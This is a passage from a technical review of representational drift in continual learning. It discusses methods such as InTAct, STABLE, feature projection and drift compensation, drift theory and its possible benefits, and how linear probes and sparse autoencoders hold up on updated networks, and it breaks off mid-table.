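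$$\mathcal{L}_{IntDrift} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\underline\delta_i^2 + \overline\delta_i^2\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs. If training brings this loss down to $\varepsilon$ or less, then for any $z$

$$|\Delta f_i(z)| \le \sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon}{\lambda}}\left(1 + \sqrt2\sum_j \frac{d_j(z)}{\overline z_j - \underline z_j}\right),$$

where $d_j(z)$ is how far $z$ lies outside the range of activation $j$. Inside the box the sum is zero. Further away the bound loosens, which leaves room for new tasks.

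The guarantee covers one layer and a fixed input to it. But new prompts also change the input that an old image sends to the classifier, from $z_{old}$ to $z_{new}$. The full change in the layer's output is

$$\Delta f(z_{new}) + W(z_{new} - z_{old}),$$

and the theorem bounds only the first term. InTAct limits the second with feature distillation on new-task images, restricted to activations inside the old ranges. This gives no guarantee for old images. After the last task on one benchmark, 96–97% of old-task activations still lay within the ranges, but an activation can move a long way without leaving its range.

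In the main tests, which are domain-incremental, each task brings a new image style or kind of corruption. Krukowski and colleagues added InTAct to KA-Prompt, an earlier prompt method, and compared the result with published KA-Prompt scores. The table gives average percent accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | KA-Prompt | With InTAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 6 | 62.91 | 62.96 |
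| ImageNet-R | 15 | 66.51 | 67.90 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 85.43 | 85.75 |
| ImageNet-Mix | 30 | 70.35 | 70.94 |

Only the ImageNet-R gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. KA-Prompt already averages its classifier weights over time, which may leave less for InTAct to fix. On CODA-Prompt, which lacks this averaging, InTAct raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 61.2% to 74.2%. However, the baseline used settings chosen for class-incremental learning, while the researchers tuned InTAct's penalties separately for each benchmark, so part of the gain may come from tuning. Removing the output bound lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the feature penalty lowered it by 1.8.

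Krukowski and colleagues also measured hidden activity in a small digit network, this time applying the feature penalty to its first hidden layer. Responses to old digits kept changing under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), but mostly leveled off under InTAct after an initial shift. InTAct is less effective when the network must choose among all classes. In a class-incremental test on five pairs of handwritten digits, a two-layer network with InTAct reached 35.3% accuracy, better than LwF's 28.6% but not far above the roughly 20% it would score if it classified only the last pair correctly.

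### STABLE: bounding the distance the weights move

*STABLE* bounds features indirectly, through the weights. Let $\theta^*$ be the trainable weights at the end of the previous task and $\rho = \|\theta - \theta^*\|$ their distance from the current weights. The optimizer sets a budget $\tau$ for $\rho$, based on the size of the weight updates during the first task, and follows the gradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{new}(\theta) + 2\lambda(\theta - \theta^*).$$

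The second term pulls the weights back toward $\theta^*$. Its strength $\lambda$ rises when $\rho$ is more than 5% over budget and decays when $\rho$ is more than 5% under. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead fixes the overall strength of its penalty in advance.

The accompanying theorem limits how much the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, can shrink. It assumes that near $\theta^*$ no score changes by more than $C_s\rho$, for some constant $C_s$. The correct class's score can then fall by at most $C_s\rho$ and any other score can rise by at most $C_s\rho$, so the margin shrinks by at most $2C_s\rho$. If $C_s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an image with a margin of 0.3 keeps a margin of at least 0.1, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

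Nobody knows $C_s$ in advance, so the researchers estimate it from score changes during training. The weights can also exceed the budget temporarily, as they did early in a task in the run the researchers examined. The budget applies to one task at a time, because $\theta^*$ moves to the latest weights after each task. With that run's budget of 0.203, the weights could in principle end up about 20 away from the first task's solution after 99 further tasks. Average forgetting rose at a slowing rate, from 4.2% after 10 tasks to 8.6% after 50 and 9.9% after 100.

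The image experiments freeze a pre-trained transformer and train LoRA modules (small low-rank additions to its weights) on two new classes per task. The table gives final class-incremental accuracy in percent. Joint training uses all the data at once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Adam | STABLE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 0.66 | 73.12 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1.30 | 88.77 | 92.32 |
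| ImageNet-A-100 | 50 | 1.25 | 62.34 | 72.68 |

Plain Adam is a weak baseline here because it is naive training. InfLoRA, a specialized LoRA method, came within 0.6, 3.8 and 0.7 points of STABLE on the three benchmarks. On ImageNet-A-100, a pull of constant strength reached at most 56.4% and a strict limit on distance reached at most 54.6%, which suggests that adapting the strength helps.

The experiments track weights and scores but do not report how far the hidden features moved. Indirect evidence suggests that these features stayed useful. After ten ImageNet-R tasks, an image-and-text network trained with STABLE classified food photographs it had never trained on with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% before the tasks. With Adam, accuracy fell to 74.8%.

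### Backward feature projection: permitting linear change

Gu and colleagues relax feature distillation by training a matrix $A$ along with the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BFP} = \|A\,h_\theta(x) - h_{old}(x)\|.$$

This is ordinary feature distillation when $A = I$. A learned $A$ lets the network rotate or stretch its features, or add new ones, as long as a linear map can still recover the old features.

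Old classes stay linearly separable for the same reason that a readout can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation. If the direction $w$ separated two classes in the old code and $h_{old}(x) = A\,h_\theta(x)$, then $A^\top w$ separates them in the new code with the same threshold. The readout still has to learn this new boundary, so the method uses replay to retrain it.

In the cow and horse example, if the matrix $A$ keeps the first two units and ignores the third, it maps a horse's new code $(1,1,3)$ back to $(1,1,0)$, so the penalty is zero. Networks usually have room for such additions to the code. In one network trained jointly on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, about 80 of the 512 feature directions were enough for nearly full accuracy.

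The table compares final class-incremental accuracy, in percent, when each penalty is added to DER++.

| Benchmark | Stored images | DER++ | With feature distillation | With backward projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 65.41 | 68.44 | 72.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 72.65 | 74.50 | 76.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 38.88 | 43.81 | 47.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 52.74 | 56.56 | 57.91 |
| TinyImageNet | 4,000 | 41.24 | 42.40 | 43.40 |

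The network and training data are the same in each row, so this is good evidence that strict feature distillation blocks some useful change. On CIFAR-10, backward projection kept CKA high for old images but let the features of new images change. But on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, fresh linear probes did about equally well on the features from the two penalties. The higher accuracy on those two datasets may come from a readout that fits the features better rather than from better separation of the classes.

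Even this looser penalty can restrict learning. On CIFAR-10, raising its weight from 0.1 to 10 lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks from 87.5% to 83.7%.

### Drift compensation: updating the stored class averages

Drift compensation lets old features move and updates the classifier to match. It normally works with a classifier that stores the average feature vector of each class, called a prototype, and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. The method discards the old images, so it cannot recompute the old prototypes from them when the network changes.

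*Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) estimates how far each average should move by observing new-task images. It records each image's features before and after training on the new task, and calls the difference $\delta_i$. With the Gaussian weights given in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), the estimated shift for a class with stored average $\mu$ is

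$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_{old}(x_i)-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

so images that started near the old average count most.

For example, suppose a network stores the average $(2,2)$ for cats and then learns horses from two images. Training moves the true cat average to $(4,2)$, but the stored one stays where it was. With $\sigma = 2$, the horse images give:

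| Image | Before | After | Shift | Distance from stored cat average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.61 |
| Horse 2 | (6, 2) | (6, 4) | (0, 2) | 4 | 0.14 |

The horse average is $(5,4)$. A cat image now has the features $(4, 2.5)$, which are 2.06 from the stored cat average and 1.80 from the horse average, so the classifier labels it "horse". Adding the weighted shift of about $(1.64, 0.36)$ moves the stored cat average to $(3.64, 2.36)$. The image is then 0.39 from the cat average, and the classifier labels it "cat". The correction reduces the distance between the stored and true cat averages from 2 to 0.52.

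The repair does not change the hidden features. Their movement causes forgetting when the average is outdated, but once the average is updated, the network can still do the old task, and the same movement could count as drift in van der Veldt and colleagues' sense.

*PTMs-TSCIL Pre-Trained Models Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) points out that nearby shifts can mislead if features do more than slide in one direction. If training had doubled every activation in the example, the correct cat average would be $(4,4)$, but the estimate from the two horse images would be about $(4.73, 5.64)$.

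In *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) instead learn a map from old features to new ones and apply it to the stored averages. With doubled activations, a linear map fitted to the two horse images would place the cat average exactly at $(4,4)$. The map can still be wrong for old classes because it is fitted only to new images. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues also found that forgetting in such classifiers did not come from features losing their ability to separate classes, which agrees with the fresh-probe results of Davari, Asadi and colleagues.

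### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Several later methods are designed to get better evidence of how old classes moved. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) uses test images, which can include old classes. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) estimates an old class's shift from similar unlabeled images, without training a map. *Navigating Semantic Drift* also corrects each class's covariance (the spread of its features) and adds a constraint on the change itself.

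*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (Xu and Krawczyk, 2026) trains two maps while the network learns the new task. A map $D$ from new features to old ones works like backward feature projection and limits how the network changes. A map $A$ from old features to new ones updates the stored averages. A further loss encourages the maps to undo each other, so that $A(D(z)) \approx z$ and $D(A(z)) \approx z$. This discourages either map from collapsing two different feature vectors into one, because the other map could not separate them again.

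The method, BiCyc, trains $A$ to follow the network's features but does not let $A$'s error influence the network. When Xu and Krawczyk did let it, accuracy dropped sharply, since the network could reduce the error by changing less. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, BiCyc reached a final accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 46.8% for AdaGauss, the method it builds on. Replacing the small neural networks used for $A$ and $D$ with linear maps lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Gu and colleagues found little benefit from a nonlinear map, but they could use replay to retrain the readout, while BiCyc has to place the old averages accurately without any old images.

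### Suppression and correction on the same benchmarks

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* compares methods that store no old images, using a ResNet-18 in all its main experiments. FeTrIL and FeCAM limit drift by freezing the network after the first task. Semantic drift compensation (SDC), learnable drift compensation (LDC) and BiCyc keep training the network and correct the class averages. The table gives final class-incremental accuracy in percent. The networks start from random weights on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and from pre-trained weights on CUB-200, a bird photograph dataset.

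| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 10 tasks | CUB-200, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeTrIL (frozen) | 34.9 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| FeCAM (frozen) | 32.4 | 21.1 | 30.9 | 40.2 | 36.2 |
| SDC | 40.6 | 32.3 | 29.5 | 50.3 | 27.9 |
| LDC | 45.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| BiCyc | 50.6 | 41.5 | 35.4 | 53.7 | 43.7 |

Correction has the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100, where the frozen networks have to classify 100 classes with features learned from only five or ten of them. But SDC scores below both frozen methods on TinyImageNet, and SDC and LDC both score below them on CUB-200 with 20 tasks, perhaps because their errors accumulate with each update.

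The comparison does not show that unrestricted change is best, because correction methods commonly also limit change by using distillation during training. EWC and LwF reach only 30.9% and 31.9% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, but they normally use a trained readout, which can favor recent classes. In *STABLE*'s 100-task ImageNet-R test, switching a prompt method called L2P from its own linear readout to class averages raised accuracy from 34.4% to 68.6%. FeCAM is a fairer comparison for the correction methods because it also classifies with stored class statistics.

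Differences in training can affect accuracy as much as differences between methods. On ImageNet-100, LDC's published accuracy is 51.4%, but Xu and Krawczyk got 41.7% when they ran its public code under their own protocol. STABLE's 88.8% on CIFAR-100 and BiCyc's 50.6% are therefore weak evidence of how the two methods compare, since STABLE started from a large pre-trained network. InTAct and STABLE both report ImageNet-R results, but InTAct's 15 tasks each included every class, while STABLE's 100 tasks each introduced two new classes.

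## Change without new tasks, and whether it helps learning

In the experiments so far, each added task brought both new data and many more weight updates. Si and Qin's curves therefore don't show how much of the drift came from new learning and how much from continued training.

Studies of mice leave the question open too. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that Khatib and colleagues found faster drift in hippocampal codes when mice returned regularly to the same environment, which suggests that repeating a familiar experience is enough to cause drift. Elyasaf and colleagues found that visiting new environments slowed drift in the code for a familiar one. In contrast, *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a model by Devalle and colleagues in which storing new memories overwrites synapses, which gradually makes activity patterns less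 alike.

### Drift on unchanging data

A network can drift without any new task, as Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows. The simplest case is a single layer, $y = Wx$, with $n$ inputs and $m < n$ outputs, which learns by Oja's rule:

$$\Delta W = \eta\, y\,(x - W^\top y)^\top.$$

The rule uses no labels. It changes the weights according to the difference between the input and its reconstruction from the output, $W^\top y$. After training, the outputs capture only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotating the outputs doesn't change which directions they capture, so if $W$ is a solution, $QW$ is an equally good one for every rotation $Q$.

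At a solution, an input with a represented part $x_\parallel$ and an ignored part $x_\perp$ causes the update

$$\Delta W = \eta\, W x_\parallel x_\perp^\top,$$

which is zero if either part is missing. Suppose there are three inputs and two outputs, the rows of $W$ are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and $\eta = 0.1$. The inputs $(2,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ leave the weights alone. The input $(2,1,1)$ changes the rows to $(1,0,0.2)$ and $(0,1,0.1)$, so both outputs now respond slightly to the third input, which they should ignore.

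Later inputs undo this tilt on average, but while it lasts they also rotate the code slightly. If the next input is $(1,-1,1)$, the code turns by about 0.015 radians, or just under one degree. Nothing reverses the turn, because the rotated network performs as well as the old one. Further turns go either way at random, so the code diffuses along the set of solutions.

The typical squared tilt is proportional to $\eta$, and each turn is proportional to $\eta$ times the tilt. The average squared turn, which sets the speed of diffusion, is therefore proportional to $\eta^3$. If the inputs have variance 1 in the represented directions and a small variance $\lambda_\perp$ in the ignored ones, the drift rate is

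$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda_\perp^2}{8}\,(m-1)(n-m).$$

Drift becomes eight times as fast when the learning rate doubles, four times as fast when the variance of the ignored inputs doubles, and twice as fast when their number of dimensions doubles. The average cosine similarity between an input's old and new codes falls roughly as $e^{-Dt}$ over $t$ updates. With $n=50$, $m=30$, $\eta=0.025$ and $\lambda_\perp=0.1$, the similarity would take about 88,000 updates to fall to 0.37.

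Pashakhanloo checked the theory on handwritten digits reduced to 20 dimensions. The drift rate rose as the number of outputs grew, because the code had more directions to rotate in, then fell to zero at 20 outputs, where the network uses every input dimension. With strong random noise added directly to the weights, drift instead keeps rising as outputs are added, so this difference could help identify the source of drift.

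A supervised network behaves somewhat differently. For a linear network with two layers and weight decay $\gamma$, the drift rate of the hidden code is

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16}\,(k-1)\left(k+2+\frac{(n-k)\lambda_\perp}{2}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of input directions that affect the answer. Some drift remains even if $\lambda_\perp = 0$. With $k=5$, a hundred ignored directions of variance 0.1 raise the last bracket from 7 to 12.

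This formula cannot explain the drift in Si and Qin's image classifier. With their starting learning rate of 0.2 and weight decay of 0.0005, $\eta^3\gamma^4$ is about $5\times10^{-16}$ per update, far too small to matter over twenty tasks. But the theory describes a linear network that has already converged, and theirs was a deep nonlinear network whose learning rate restarted with every task, so continued updating could still have changed its internal representations in ways the formula leaves out.

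van der Veldt and colleagues cite Pashakhanloo for the claim that drift speeds up when a network learns additional tasks. The 2025 paper does not test this. Its inputs come from an unchanging distribution, its networks never receive a second task, and it explicitly leaves out irrelevant inputs that appear in a separate context. New tasks might well speed up drift by bringing in inputs that an old task ignores, but that is an extrapolation from the theory.

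### What keeps the answers right

Without correction, random movement would eventually carry a network away from its good solutions. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, trained a network by gradient descent with weight decay and a little random noise at every step. Once the training error was near zero, the weights kept moving among solutions, and the error on new examples stayed small. In a second run, the researchers froze the readout at this point and let the hidden weights drift randomly without a learning signal, and the error rose substantially.

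So stability required continuing correction, but the second run removed two kinds of correction at once. The readout could no longer adjust to changes in the code, and the hidden weights no longer received gradients that would keep the code usable. Anthes and colleagues' experiments show that a fixed readout can keep working if training restricts how the code changes. A third run that froze the readout but kept training the hidden weights would show how much each correction contributed.

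Li and colleagues also tracked the strongest pattern in the hidden activity of a small ReLU network. The way this pattern divided the inputs stayed aligned with their labels, while the units contributing to it gradually changed. Si and Qin's replay networks similarly kept their class structure while individual codes changed. Because stable class structure and changing codes also occur together without new tasks, finding both in a network doesn't show whether new tasks caused the drift.

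### Movement toward sparser codes

The solutions of Oja's network are all equivalent, so its drift has no preferred direction. In other networks, some solutions are less sensitive to small weight changes than others, and noise tends to move the weights toward them. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with the loss $L = (xy)^2$ for two weights. The loss is zero wherever $y = 0$, but it rises more slowly around that line near $x = 0$. Suppose noise moves the weights from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 0.1)$. The gradient is $(0.04, 0.8)$, so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 mostly restores $y$ but also lowers $x$ by 0.004. If noise moves $y$ to $-0.1$ instead, the step lowers $x$ by the same amount. The weights therefore move gradually toward the flatter region whichever way noise changes $y$.

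The main network has one hidden layer and learns to predict what an agent will see next as it moves along a corridor. Performance leveled off quickly. Over a much longer period of further noisy training, fewer hidden units stayed active, and those that did carried more information about the agent's position. Eventually the number of active units also leveled off, but their tuning kept changing. Nearly all of the 1,151 simulations, which varied the task, the learning rule and the noise, showed fast learning followed by slow, directed change. With gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after convergence.

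Networks trained with the Adam optimizer became sparser even without added noise. Si and Qin used Adam to train their recurrent network, so part of its drift may have occurred even without new tasks.

Ratzon and colleagues found a similar trend in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus, three from mice and one from rats. As the animals spent more time in an environment, fewer cells were active or tuned to place, and the average cell became more informative about the animal's location. In a fifth dataset, where mice had known the environment for six to nine days before recording began, neither measure changed.

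### Robustness and its cost

Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, argue that drift protects memories. Their network has 15 inputs, 12 hidden units and one output with a fixed readout. Each unit's activity equals its input current but cannot go below 0 or above 5. To simulate drift, they change the weights at random while keeping the outputs for all stored input–output pairs exactly the same.

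This movement tends to push units to their minimum or maximum activity, because more weight settings produce those values than any value in between. For example, only one input current gives an activity of 3, but any current below 0 gives 0 and any current above 5 gives 5. The table compares two networks whose readout adds the activities of two units and should give 5.

| Input currents | Activities | Output | Output if both currents rise by 0.5 |
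|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 3) | 5 | 6 |
| (8, −4) | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The second network tolerates the disturbance, whether it comes from noise or from learning something else. But if the correct answer changed to 6, the network would have no gradient to follow, because small weight changes do not affect its output. In the simulations, drift made the outputs more robust to random weight changes, but networks that started with larger weights, similar to those produced by drift, learned fewer pairs. Drift here increases stability but reduces plasticity, whereas in Si and Qin's anchoring experiment, networks that drifted more learned new tasks better.

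Natrajan and Fitzgerald restore plasticity with a separate step called allocation. Before the network learns a new pair, allocation sets the currents for the new input near 2.5, in the middle of the range, without changing the currents for stored inputs. With allocation, the network could store about as many pairs as it had inputs.

They then tested continual learning by adding pairs one at a time, using gradient descent on the new pair only. Some networks drifted between additions and others did not. New learning disturbed the input currents for old pairs equally in both groups, but the networks that had drifted made smaller errors on those pairs. This is the best evidence that drift can help, because the learning procedure was the same with and without drift. The result also challenges van der Veldt and colleagues' view of drift as a byproduct.

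The result may not carry over to larger networks. The construction works only if there are no more stored pairs than inputs, and the coordinates it uses for allocation depend on every input, including those the network has not learned yet. The benefit seems to come from the kind of code that drift reaches. The share of units at their limits leveled off after an initial period, while the code kept changing. Later drift should therefore add little protection, and a method that moved the units to their limits directly might protect old memories just as well.

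### Loss of plasticity

Inactive units may also contribute to loss of plasticity, the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. This decline can happen even if the network does not need to remember old tasks. One explanation van der Veldt and colleagues give is that the weights move away from their random starting values, from which the network learns most easily. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input adds to the problem because its incoming weights receive no gradient. Ratzon and colleagues found that noisy training produced more of these units in their simulations, but they did not test whether the sparser networks learned new tasks more slowly.

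Several remedies for a network's declining ability to learn reset some of its weights, pull all of them back toward their starting values, or add noise. Combined with replay, these remedies could increase both drift and the ability to learn. Finding that a network drifts more and learns better is therefore weak evidence that drift helped it learn.

Measuring loss of plasticity requires comparing the trained network with a newly initialized one on the same new task. Si and Qin measured new-task accuracy without this comparison, so their anchoring experiment does not show whether the unanchored networks lost plasticity over the sequence or whether drift prevented such a loss.

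### DriftNet's saved copies

In *Drift to Remember*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) claim that adding drift to a network reduces forgetting. Their system, DriftNet, trains one network with noise and saves copies of its weights at regular intervals. It then groups the copies by their losses on a small buffer of old examples, so that each group corresponds to a task. For a test input, it uses the group whose copies' predictions differ least.

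The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "stable" baseline keeps a fixed number of recent copies.

| Test | DriftNet | Stable baseline | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 80.2 | 19.2 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks | 41.8 | 12.8 | 49.3 |
| Four text datasets, GPT-2 | 70.4 | 18.3 | 80.4 |

Drift may not explain most of the gap between DriftNet and the baseline, because the baseline also lacks the grouping and selection of copies. Other tests isolate the effect of noise better. Adding noise made no significant difference with batches of 16 images, which already make the updates noisy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 51.9% to 60.4% with batches of 3,000.

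Noise helps by making the copies from one task different from each other. They still agree on that task's inputs but disagree on others, so the system can use their agreement to choose the right group. In a simple regression test, it chose correctly 50% of the time (chance level) with very little noise and 94% of the time with a moderate amount.

This is a benefit of storing varied copies of a network. The copies used for old tasks no longer change, and the network that keeps training does not have to perform those tasks. Du and colleagues therefore do not show that drift helps a single network keep its old skills while learning new ones.

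### Separating a benefit from a side effect

A large change in the code cannot help learning by itself. Reordering a ReLU network's hidden units along with their weights may change the measured code completely, but gradient descent continues as before, with the units in the new order. The same is true of rotations in Oja's network, where rotating the weights from $W$ to $QW$ also rotates the update from $\Delta W$ to $Q\,\Delta W$. Drift can affect later learning only if it also changes something else, such as how sparse the code is or how sensitive the outputs are to weight changes.

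An experiment could measure how much drift comes from updating alone, without penalizing movement. Researchers would train a network on its first task, save a copy, continue training on the same data with the usual learning rate restarts, and compare the result with the saved copy. Training a third network for the same number of updates on new tasks with replay would show how much more drift the new tasks add.

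The saved copy and the continued network would then learn the same new task. If they were equally accurate on the first task beforehand, a consistent difference in how fast they learned or how much they forgot would show whether drift had helped or harmed the continued network. Another network, made equally sparse directly, without the drift, would show whether the drift itself was necessary. The networks should also have weights of similar size, since Natrajan and Fitzgerald found that large starting weights alone can make learning harder.

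## Old probes and feature dictionaries on an updated network

Researchers often fit a linear probe to a network's activations to detect a property of the input, or fit a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and label its features. They then keep using these tools after the network has changed. The probe or SAE stays fixed while the network's representations change, so it can fail even if the information is still there. This can happen while the network performs well, as with the support vector machines that failed while the readout worked. If the network's answers have also gone wrong, the network may have lost the information, or it may still hold it in a form that the old probe or SAE cannot use.

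### What a retrained readout recovers

In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, newly trained readouts recovered most of the accuracy that the old readouts lost under naive training. Anthes and colleagues count the recovered part as misalignment and the rest as forgetting. Widening the last hidden layer reduced both, though it did not change how well the network first learned each task. The researchers suggest that correcting the readout might prevent most of the accuracy loss without restricting the hidden layers.

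But a fresh readout can also draw on features from other tasks, such as fur, which helps to separate cats from cars whether or not the network once trained on cats. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compare what a network loses with what it gained from the task. If accuracy on a task is $b$ before the network trains on it, $p$ just afterward and $q$ some tasks later, the relative forgetting is

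$$\frac{p - q}{p - b}.$$

Suppose a fresh probe scores 75% before the network trains on a task, 88% just afterward and 76% later. The probe's score has dropped by 12 of the 13 points that training added, so relative forgetting is 0.92. The network's own readout might go from 20%, which is chance for five classes, to 88% and then 26%. It loses 62 of the 68 points it gained, so its relative forgetting is almost the same, at 0.91.

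Hess and colleagues trained networks naively on 19 five-class tasks from MiniImageNet. For all but the first few tasks, fresh probes lost nearly all the accuracy they had gained, as the original readouts did. To examine the early tasks, where probes seemed to lose less, the researchers trained a second set of networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Right after training on a task, probes on the full network beat probes on the network that had skipped it by 12 to 23 percentage points. By the end of the sequence, the lead was 0.1 to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish clearly from zero. Nearly everything probes could still read about an early task was therefore also available in a network that had never trained on it. Features shared by many tasks may likewise explain much of why *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* found little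 representation forgetting.

In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) repeated the probe measurement with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Averaged over five runs, probe accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to what it was before the network trained on that task.

*Diagnosing Catastrophe* partly answers this objection. Its fresh readouts also did fairly well on tasks the network had not yet trained on, but their accuracy on a task jumped when the network first trained on it and stayed above the earlier level as the network learned more tasks. The jump shows that training on the task added useful features. It is less certain that those features survived, because later tasks also add general features, which could keep accuracy above its old level even if everything specific to the task were gone. The comparison with a network that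 never trained on the task accounts for this, so it is the stronger test. The two experiments also used different networks, and pretraining on CIFAR-10 may have made the representations in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* more durable. Repeating that paper's experiment with one task left out at a time would show how much of the recovery came from memory.

Lost features can also matter for tasks the network has not learned yet. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on all the copies' representations together. On a task outside the sequence, this probe scored 36.5 points higher than a probe on an untrained network, while a probe on the single naively trained network scored 24.9 points higher. Replay with 20 stored images per class did no better than naive training, with a gain of 24.7 points. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) gained 32.1 points and, unlike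 replay, preserved some information that could only have come from the old task.

### Sparse autoencoders fitted after one task

A fresh readout shows whether the network can still separate the old classes, but not which internal features survived. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, follow individual features. After task $t$ they train an SAE on the network's activations $h_t(x)$ for that task's images, then freeze its encoder $E_t$. After $s$ more tasks they apply the encoder to the new activations, first directly and then through a linear map back to the old code:

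$$z_{new} = E_t(h_{t+s}), \qquad z_{mapped} = E_t(Wh_{t+s} + b).$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ to bring the new activations as close as possible to the old ones on the task's training images and test the result on other images. A feature counts as active for the task if it exceeds its own average activation on at least 5% of the images. The table shows what can happen to a feature that was active at first.

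| Category | Result after later training |
|---|---|
| Retained | Active on the new activations |
| Seemingly deleted | Inactive on the new activations |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active again after the linear map |
| Decodable | Inactive even after the map, but a linear classifier can predict it with an F1 score above 0 |
| Lost | Inactive even after the map, with an F1 score of 0 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. The deletion ratio is the share of initially active features that become inactive. If 10 of 40 active features become inactive, the ratio is 0.25. If the linear map then reactivates 8 of those 10, the ratio falls to 0.05.

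Filus and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with naive training, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), LwF and DER++, the form of replay that also preserves the network's old scores on stored images. The accuracies below are percentages for CIFAR-10 split into two tasks. The last column gives the ranking they read from their plots for the two-task sequences.

| Method | First task, before task 2 | First task, after task 2 | Second task | Deletion ratio |
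|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 | Among the highest |
| EWC | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 | Among the highest |
| LwF | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 | Lower |
| DER++ | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 | Lower |

Of the four, only LwF kept its first-task accuracy almost unchanged, so only its network meets the performance condition for drift. The others had both changing representations and forgetting. The EWC networks were already 21 points behind naively trained ones after the first task, when there were no old weights for the penalty to protect, so other training settings must have differed. The high deletion ratio is therefore weak evidence about EWC in general. In Si and Qin's experiment, a strong EWC penalty kept the representations nearly unchanged.

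The linear map restored many of the inactive features. On two tasks of 20 classes from TinyImageNet, it reduced the deletion ratio under LwF to almost zero. Filus and colleagues also trained linear probes on the first task's original activations and applied them unchanged after the second task. With the map, the probes regained all of their lost accuracy under LwF and most of it under every other method. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network usually gave slightly worse results and never restored more than three additional features.

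Over ten TinyImageNet tasks, deletion ratios rose with every method as the network learned more tasks. The map still reduced them considerably, more so under LwF than under DER++. DER++ had the best overall accuracy, but individual features were easier to predict from the activations of LwF networks. An old dictionary can therefore give a worse description of the network that performs better on old tasks.

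Filus and colleagues found no lost features, but their criterion makes this outcome almost certain. If a feature is present in 5% of the images, a classifier that guesses by coin toss has a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1 score is then 0.09, which is enough for the feature to count as decodable. One feature they counted as decodable had an F1 score of 0.28. They acknowledge that such low scores may mean only that a feature is marginally recoverable.

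The objection of Hess and colleagues also applies to recovered features. Because the linear map is fitted to old-task images, it may rebuild a feature for fur from what the network learned about animals in later tasks. Fitting the same map to a network that was never trained on the old task would show how many features the map can appear to recover without that training.

### Features that fade and features that turn

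Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the ways in which a single feature can become unreadable. They treat a layer's activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input:

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

Later training can rotate a vector $\phi_i$ or change its length. Either change can leave an existing reader misaligned. It can also reduce the feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how separate the feature is from the others:

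$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

The table follows a feature with the vector $(1,0)$ and a fixed reader that takes the first unit's activation as the feature's strength. The last two columns show the reader's output for each feature at strength 1, which should be 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

| Change | First vector | Second vector | Capacity of first feature | Reading from first | Reading from second |
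|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both rotate by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
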